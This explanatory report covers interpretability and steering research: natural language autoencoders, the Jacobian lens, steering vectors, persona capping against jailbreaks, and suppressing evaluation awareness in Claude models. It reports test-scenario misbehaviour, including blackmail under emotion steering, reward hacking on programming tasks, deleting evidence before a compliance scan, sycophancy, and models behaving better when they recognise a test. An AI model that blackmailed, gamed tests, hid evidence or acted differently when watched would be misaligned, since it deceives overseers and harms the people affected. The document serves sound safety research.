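5. Training makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely and also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer to h.

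A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

### Measuring the reconstruction

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and every activation is scaled to length 1. Suppose there are two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.1), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, −0.28), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.128, which average 0.104. The FVE is then 1 − 0.104/0.5, or about 0.79. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

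The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after the preparatory training and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning, which left 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part may be important, because FVE depends mostly on how well a description covers whatever varies most between ordinary texts. A faint signal of the kind an auditor is looking for might hardly affect the score.

Anthropic trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a layer two-thirds of the way up the model, and tested them on five tasks where it knew in advance what an activation should contain. Scores on these tasks rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on classification. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tasks. The target models differ too much for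 a fair comparison, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

These tasks show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that a developer needs an NLA to get the information. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five.

NLAs have an advantage over oracles when a developer doesn't know what to ask. In the audit of Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions pointed researchers to faulty training data they had not been looking for. With an oracle, a developer has to ask a question, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6, rewording a question could move the score by 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

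However, NLAs require much more compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer means generating 5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read.

### The J-lens and the J-space

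The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives only a ranked list of words for each activation, but it doesn't use a second language model that could invent things. It improves on the logit lens, an older technique that converts an activation from a middle layer into word scores as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens often produces gibberish for earlier layers, because a model may represent the same concept in different directions at different depths.

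Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how a small change in a middle layer affects the last one. If a researcher nudges one number in an activation, every number in the last layer shifts a little. The table of all these rates of change is the Jacobian. For each layer ℓ, the J-lens uses the average

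J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Including later positions means that the lens also picks up words that the model is not about to write but might write further on.

Averaging separates what a direction usually does from what it happens to do in one text. Suppose a small push along some direction changes the score for "rabbit" by +2 in one prompt and +1 in another, and the score for "the" by +3 and −3. The averages are 1.5 and 0, so the lens connects the direction with "rabbit" and ignores "the". To read an activation h, the researcher computes

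softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the model's own table for converting a final activation into word scores, norm rescales the result and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next word of the output. The basic version of the lens misses any concept that takes more than one token to name.

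The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as only those activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few directions. They say the cut-off for "a few" is somewhat arbitrary, and they tried several.

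### The claim of a global workspace

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of those processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job in a language model. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

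Part of the evidence comes from an experiment described in Popular Rationalism's *The Test That Knows It Is a Test*, in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, but the swap changed its answer when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. According to Anthropic, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. With the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

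The lens selects J-space directions by their effect on words, so it's no surprise that they affect what a model reports. The author and capital experiments are more informative, since changing the direction for one word leads the model to another word that depends on the first. Another test compares the parts of a concept's representation inside and outside the J-space. The researchers scaled the two parts to equal strength before swapping them, so that a difference in strength could not explain the result. According to Popular Rationalism, the part inside often changed the model's report, while the part outside hardly ever did.

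The comparison with the brain is imperfect because a brain's workspace broadcasts through loops, while the J-space broadcasts within a single pass up the model's layers. The researchers also found no clearly separate input processors in the model, and could not tell whether concepts compete for entry to the J-space as sharply as they do in the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory, wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they corresponded with Lindsey while the paper was being revised, and that some of the revisions responded to their questions. This exchange gave the paper expert scrutiny, but it was not an independent replication.

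Tests on small open-weight models give mixed support. *Small models have a global workspace* reports reading and steering the intermediate steps of two-step questions in some of the models. But in each model, at most one valid answer was readable in the relevant layers before the model gave it. If a workspace's contents must be reportable, these models have only part of one. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, got just 7 of 90 questions right, which left little successful reasoning to examine. Larger tests should follow, as Neuronpedia now offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open-weight models, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

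How useful the J-space is to a developer depends on how much of a model's reasoning passes through it. If careful planning has to pass through it, a monitor could look for that planning there. But Anthropic found that most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A monitor that reads only the J-space might therefore miss a bad habit that the model carries out as automatically as it applies grammar.

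### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee truth

NLA training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. In principle, the verbaliser could write "banana" wherever it would otherwise write "French" and score just as well once the reconstructor had learned the code. Something similar happened in early experiments without the preparatory training, when some runs degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose.

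To test for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions and gave them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, though these changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences lowered FVE more, but that also removes information. The researchers think a code could still emerge with enough further training.

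Invented details, or confabulations, are a more immediate problem. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage never named. The preparatory training probably contributes to such errors. Opus 4.5 had access to the whole text and could quote from it, whereas the verbaliser has to write in the same detailed style from a single activation. A wrong detail can also help with reconstruction if it is on the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing false but relevant claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false and unrelated ones. Still, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so that stage doesn't fix the problem, though it doesn't seem to be the main cause either.

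The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across several of the last ten tokens were also more reliable. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but this can't establish whether a particular claim is true. In practice, the researchers look for repeated themes and distrust individual details.

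These rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. They may not work for claims that the model suspects a test or is planning a rhyme, because there is nothing to compare those claims with.

One way to test a claim about planning is to change it. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, changing "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" as well. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them:

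h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

At a high enough strength α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. The edit was also full of the word "mouse", which might have made "mouse" more likely whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment changed only "reward" to "penalty" in a description of which numbers earned a reward, and the model switched from even numbers to odd ones more often than it did with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, though it supports only the edited claim and not everything else in the description.

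Outside researchers have been careful about calling descriptions false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong about the model's computation, but the post calls it "implausible" rather than false because nobody can rule out that the model was somehow representing dogs.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding a known concept to the activation. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports that an NLA named concepts added this way, with no false positives in four control conditions. The comment has had no formal review, and an NLA may read an artificially added concept more easily than one the model formed itself. Viswanath relates the result to a doubt raised by Neel Nanda, who did not trust NLAs enough to be sure that the ground truth in a set of case studies was correct.

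False positives can be much more common elsewhere. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied NLAs to the differences between original and fine-tuned models, each fine-tuned model having its own target word. Most target words rarely appeared in descriptions of models with other targets, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was not the target. Someone who checked only the model trained on "book" would have thought the NLA was working very well. Before treating a word as a finding, an auditor needs to know how often the NLA produces it for unrelated activations.

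WorkspaceBench tests tools of this kind on a larger scale, with 3,356 questions in 27 families on subjects including safety and logical reasoning. It measures how well a tool can read the intermediate results a model computes on the way to an answer. For example, if a model has to identify a country before it can name the capital, an accurate reading from the middle layers should mention the country. But a test like this depends on the model taking the expected steps. If the model has memorised the capital and skips the country, a tool that correctly leaves the country out will be marked wrong.

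## Changing behaviour by steering activations

Researchers steer a model to test whether it uses the information they have found in its activations. Developers can also steer a model to correct unwanted behaviour.

### Making and adding a steering vector

Researchers collect texts that show a trait and texts that don't, run the model on both sets, and average the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

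v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

To steer, they add it to each new activation h at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference-in-means. If the examples come in matched pairs, such as a flattering and a frank answer to the same question, researchers usually call it contrastive activation addition.

Suppose two French texts have activations (7, 1) and (5, 3), which average (6, 2). Two English texts have activations (4, −3) and (2, −1), which average (3, −2). Subtracting the English average from the French average gives (3, 4), the same French vector as before, with length 5 and unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

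Activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others, so adding a vector that disrupts one layer may have no effect in another. Researchers therefore often give the strength as a fraction of the typical length, or norm, of the activations at that layer. If the average norm on ordinary text is 10, a strength of 0.05 adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units of French, or (0.3, 0.4). This moves the English sentence from (4, −3) to (4.3, −2.6). A strength of 0.5 adds 5 units and moves it to (7, 1).

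A strength of 0.05 is a bigger push in a real model than in this toy one. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1% of the activation's length (1/√10,000 = 0.01), so adding 5% along one direction is about five times the typical component.

### Removing, setting and limiting a direction

Adding the same vector to every activation is crude, because some activations already represent the trait strongly. Other methods first take the activation's dot product with the unit direction v to get a score s, then adjust the activation based on s.

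Researchers remove a direction v from an activation h by subtracting the amount s of v that h contains: h′ = h − s × v. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in language models by removing a single direction.

Researchers can also set the strength of an SAE feature. In the usual procedure, which *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes, they change the feature's strength from z to a chosen value a, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This changes only that feature's contribution, so the new activation is h′ = h + (a − z) × d, where h is the original activation and d is the feature's direction.

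Two more methods act only when the score falls below a threshold m. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) takes m from a classifier trained on examples with and without the trait. One method moves every low-scoring activation to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold, so activations just below the threshold change very little. With m = 2.5, for example, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of 0 becomes 5.

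The last method is activation capping, from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. Despite the name, their version sets a minimum score τ:

h′ = h − min(s − τ, 0) × v

If the score is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to exactly τ. This is how the methods treat the toy sentences:

| Method | English sentence (4, −3), score 0 | French sentence (7, 1), score 5 |
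|---|---|---|
| Add 5 units of French | (7, 1) | (10, 5) |
| Remove French | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Set the French SAE feature to 2 | (5.2, −1.4) | (5.2, −1.4) |
| Move to a target of 4 if the score is below 2.5 | (6.4, 0.2) | (7, 1) |
| Set a minimum of 2 | (5.2, −1.4) | (7, 1) |

Plain addition gives the French sentence a score of 10, twice its normal value. The later layers may never have received such an activation in training, so we have no reason to expect them to produce sensible text.

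### Limiting drift from the assistant persona

Language models can play many characters, and Lu and colleagues used capping to keep them in their default one, the helpful assistant. To find the direction that separates the assistant from other characters, they had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, with 1,200 responses per role. They subtracted the average activation of the role-playing responses from that of the models' normal responses and called the difference the Assistant Axis.

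In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but all drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The further a reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

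The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to take on a harmful persona. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each model. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the scores from the role-playing experiment, roughly the average score of the assistant's own responses. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

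Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. After a 60% cut, roughly 26% to 35% would still work. The researchers also chose the best of many combinations of layers and minimums, apparently using the same tests they report, so the result may look somewhat better than it should. They also tried the chosen settings in separate conversations. In one, Llama without capping endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the user's distress and encouraged contact with other people.

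None of the three was a frontier model or had been trained to reason at length, and Qwen's optional reasoning mode was off. Calibration is another problem. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's activations in some language normally score below the English minimum, capping will alter them even when nothing is wrong.

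### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its own production models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The researchers stress that the resulting emotion vectors don't imply that Claude feels anything.

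One test was a scenario in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to ever blackmail him. At a strength of 0.05, steering had these effects:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
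| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

The same two vectors affected reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without doing what the task intended. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Steering against the "calm" vector also increased reward hacking.

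Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so negative emotion alone doesn't explain the effect. In one of the programming tasks, steering towards "desperate" raised reward hacking from 30% to 100% of attempts, with no clear sign of desperation in the text. A monitor could have caught the bad code, but reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the cause.

The steering results matter because part of the other evidence for the emotion vectors has a simpler explanation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method using fixed word vectors, which ignore context, instead of a language model. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotions, even in stories that never named them, because the other words in a story are associated with its emotion. This baseline can't explain the effects of steering. It also can't test another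 of Anthropic's experiments, in which the researchers changed only a number in the prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken, and the activity of the emotion vectors changed with it.

Steering can change behaviours that developers didn't mean to change. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of +0.1, it told a user who claimed to paint the future that this was a "profound gift". So a developer who made the model calmer to prevent blackmail might also make it more sycophantic. Herbster and colleagues cite a benchmark, SteeringSafety, which also found that steering often changes behaviours other than the target.

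A narrow measurement can hide such problems. When the researchers steered strongly away from "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. Exposing the affair doesn't count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would make the strongest steering look safer than it was.

### Uneven effects and loss of coherence

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on particular inputs. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered the open-weight model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy on 128 test items. On average, the gap between the model's raw scores for two possible answers moved 4.2 points in the intended direction, but on at least seven items it moved 1.5 points or more in the wrong direction.

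Whole traits also differ in how easy they are to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict this before any steering takes place. They made vectors from 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, for six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each vector, they measured how much the model's preference for the desired answer rose as they increased the strength. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

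SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance with the trait + variance without it),

where each variance is summed over all the dimensions. In the toy example, ‖v‖² is 25 and each pair of texts has a variance of 2, so the ratio is 25/4, or 6.25. If the texts were four times as far from their averages, the vector would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 25/64, or 0.39.

The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, or 0.74 when the researchers controlled for the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, vectors with a high ratio also pointed close to that direction. A developer could use the ratio to discard unpromising vectors with little computation. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and the researchers did not check whether the models could still write fluently while steered.

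Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. Adding a fixed vector restored both traits but lowered scores on three tests of general ability, even at the best strength. It also made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations, and in the compassion test their writing became less coherent over ten turns. The two threshold methods restored the traits about as well with less repetition. The reflecting method preserved general ability best, probably because it changes each activation only as much as needed.

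### Whether a vector works through its named concept

Even a reliable steering vector may not work for the reason its name suggests. An "anti-sycophancy" vector might make a model disagree with people more, or disturb it in a way that happens to favour the right answers. Researchers usually test for this by comparing the vector with random ones of the same length. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the real vector, so the real vector easily outperforms them.

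Luo and colleagues used 960 control vectors in three groups of 320. The first group was fully random, and the second was random within the eight main directions of variation in the activations. For the third, they randomly chose which example in each original pair to count as having the trait. They scaled every vector so that it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. The last column below gives the share of controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

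| Control | Stronger effect than the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main directions | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector's average effect was clearly larger than those of the first two groups. Its difference from the third group was not significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01 set in advance. But the four shuffled vectors that had larger effects than the real vector all had cosine similarities to it above 0.8, so they were largely copies of the vector they were supposed to test.

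To see how this happens in the toy example, suppose every French–English pair differs by (3, 4). Shuffling the labels turns some of these differences into (−3, −4), but their sum still lies along the French direction or its exact opposite, unless they cancel out. The better the pairs agree, the more the shuffled vectors resemble the real one. The experiment therefore shows that the vector does more than a random disturbance would, but not whether it acts on sycophancy in particular. However, a vector that made a model continue English text in French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although the passes depended on fairly strict statistical assumptions.

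A related problem with SAE-style features is that two features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that both respond to green things and promote the word "green". Suppressing the first changes the model's answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, but suppressing the second does not. The second mostly feeds into later features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it does change the model's answer to a question about the hex value of green.

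The team then tested whether such connections could predict which features would steer the model. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which had a steering effect on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 meant it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average. Given only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355, still far from reliable.

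Researchers strengthened several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. The others connected to features for talking about desperation. An auditor who steered with one of those could wrongly conclude that desperation has no effect on the model.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench was the first large comparison of steering with its alternatives. Wu and colleagues tried to make two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, include a given concept in their answers to ordinary requests. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that mentioned the concept but was otherwise incoherent got 0.

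Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering methods, only ReFT-r1, which learns its direction from labelled examples, was competitive with them. SAEs did worse than plain difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this was partly due to how researchers had chosen the SAE features. They used posts that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They matched the features of a Gemma-2-9B SAE to these tags and tuned the strength separately for each feature. The SAE then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not to prompting. They kept only the best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a developer can't count on finding one for any particular concept.

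Prompting has an advantage in this kind of test because post-training teaches models to follow instructions like "include baseball". But alignment work often involves cases where instructions are less dependable, such as when a user has told the model to lie. An auditor may also want to change something without mentioning it in the text, as when Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

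Herbster and colleagues' results are closer to this use. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, their threshold methods raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. They attribute AxBench's weaker results for steering largely to the examples used to make the vectors and the choice of layer. But they used much larger models and a different task, so their study doesn't show that AxBench's ranking is wrong.

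The same honesty vector also helped a copy of Llama that fine-tuning on risky financial data had made less honest. The better of the two methods raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%. Steering could therefore quickly correct a model that fine-tuning has damaged, without more training.

### Use in research and in released products

Published accounts of developers steering their own models come from research and testing. Anthropic has steered several Claude models in experiments and audits, but it does not describe serving a steered model to customers in normal use. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that using capping in production was still an open challenge, and they mention steering during training as a possible alternative. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a developer could monitor emotion vectors in deployment and, if the "desperate"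 vector became very active, send the output for human review or steer the model back towards calm.

Herbster and colleagues think threshold methods could in principle stay on all the time, because they don't change well-behaved activations. But in their own results on Llama, ordinary text unrelated to honesty often scored near or below the honesty threshold. The method that moves activations to a fixed target therefore altered the activations for that text too, which made the model less capable.

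## Checking whether good behaviour depends on the model knowing it is tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, but misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it misbehaves in 10% of the remaining 20%, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. A model that misbehaves in 2% of tempting situations, whether tested or not, would get the same score but misbehave one-fifth as often in ordinary use.

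In September 2025, the outside tester Apollo Research found little deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model knew it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios that give the model a chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explained that the model often said it recognised these tests, so its behaviour in them probably did not represent how it would act in real situations of that kind (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison).

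Suspicion can also make a model safer. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's view that if a real situation seems outlandish to the model, voicing doubts is better than playing along with something harmful.

### Detecting awareness that the model does not state

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. To find awareness that the model does not state, researchers have to look at its activations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic did this with a verbaliser, the half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that turns activations into text.

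The researchers took transcripts from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour in another, and removed those that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They applied the verbaliser to the activation just before each of the model's replies, and a grader checked whether the resulting description mentioned a test. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, usually without the model saying so.

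In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a fictional darknet market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as a real danger. But the verbaliser's descriptions identified the exchange as a safety evaluation, which nothing in the model's written reasoning indicated.

As a control, the researchers ran the same check on 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They found unstated awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, so the verbaliser does not describe everything as a test. But programming is usually less dramatic than an audit, and Anthropic notes that the model might more often mistake high-stakes real work for a test.

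Other NLA results show a similar gap. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that NLA descriptions identified an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough* attributes the same figure to Anthropic, along with 16% for a test involving destructive code and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The SWE-bench result is surprising because those tasks don't tempt the model to misbehave, but the model may recognise them because they are public.

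These figures depend on the tool and on how researchers count. For Mythos Preview, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. For Claude Opus 4.6, researchers looked for awareness in a blackmail test using an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's answer for even one token suggested a test. If the oracle wrongly suggested a test on 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of transcripts from a model with no awareness. This makes the very high rate Anthropic found hard to interpret, although changes in the rate are still informative.

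Researchers can also make hidden awareness show up in the model's text. One way is to exaggerate whatever distinguishes a new model from an older one. Researchers do this by changing the raw scores from which the new model picks its next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose "test" scores 1 in the old model and 3 in the new one, while "first" scores 4 in both. The new model is more likely to output "first". With α = 1, "test" rises to 5 and "first" stays at 4, so the amplified model is more likely to output "test". Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that amplifying the differences from Claude Sonnet 4 made the model say more often that it was being tested, including in a scenario where the unamplified model had not.

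Another way is to have the model write the user's next message. When researchers did this with Claude Opus 4.5 on transcripts of misalignment tests, the model sometimes wrote a user message saying that this was a test, and occasionally one with instructions for grading the transcript.

Claude models now state more often that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, did so significantly more than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 later stated this suspicion even more often.

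### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

None of these measurements shows whether awareness changes what a model does. To find out, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it in Sonnet 4.5 and ran the tests again:

1. They chose 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
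2. They steered the model against one direction at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get a visible effect without making the model incoherent, and discarded garbled transcripts.
3. They reran the tests and measured both how often the model mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved.
4. They did the same with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the SAE features they were studying.

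The main test was a set of 100 "honeypots", invented situations where the model could easily do something wrong for its own benefit. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of cases it wrote that it suspected a test.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, it still never misbehaved. For most of the rest, it misbehaved 1–5% of the time. The highest rate was 8–9%, below the roughly 11% that the older Sonnet 4 reached without steering. The random features reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour.

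In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been sharing its proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, and the model can delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nobody will log its actions. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused. With one of the testing directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested may have affected its behaviour without appearing in the text.

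In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. When steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, it misbehaved in one or a few of the 50, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering.

The researchers also steered a snapshot from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training. Suppressing test awareness increased the snapshot's misbehaviour more than the final model's, sometimes raising it above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that the later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests, though awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement.

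In longer automated audits, suppression mostly made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own.

### Results for later models

Anthropic suspected that its training had increased Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. For Opus 4.5, it stopped training on scenarios that resembled honeypots, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the rate was about the same. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had also trained the model to consider the motives behind users' requests, which can include testing.

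Anthropic then repeated the suppression experiment on Opus 4.5 and later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 and the card for Mythos Preview use a similar method, but with different directions and strengths.

| Model | Suppressed | More misbehaviour | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 10 SAE features and 4 prompt-based vectors | Honeypots: from 0% to at most 8–9%. Research sabotage: from 0% to a few percent. Audits: more compliance with harmful instructions | Financial crimes: 0% throughout |
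| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Several SAE features and 4 prompt-based vectors | Audits: modest rise. Blackmail: slight rise with some vectors | Research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, biology questions |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 prompt-based vectors | Audits: moderate rise with one vector, mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing, deceiving users, sycophancy, biology questions |
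| Mythos Preview, April 2026 (early version) | 3 prompt-based vectors | Audits: moderate rise, mainly in cooperation with misuse | Limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation |

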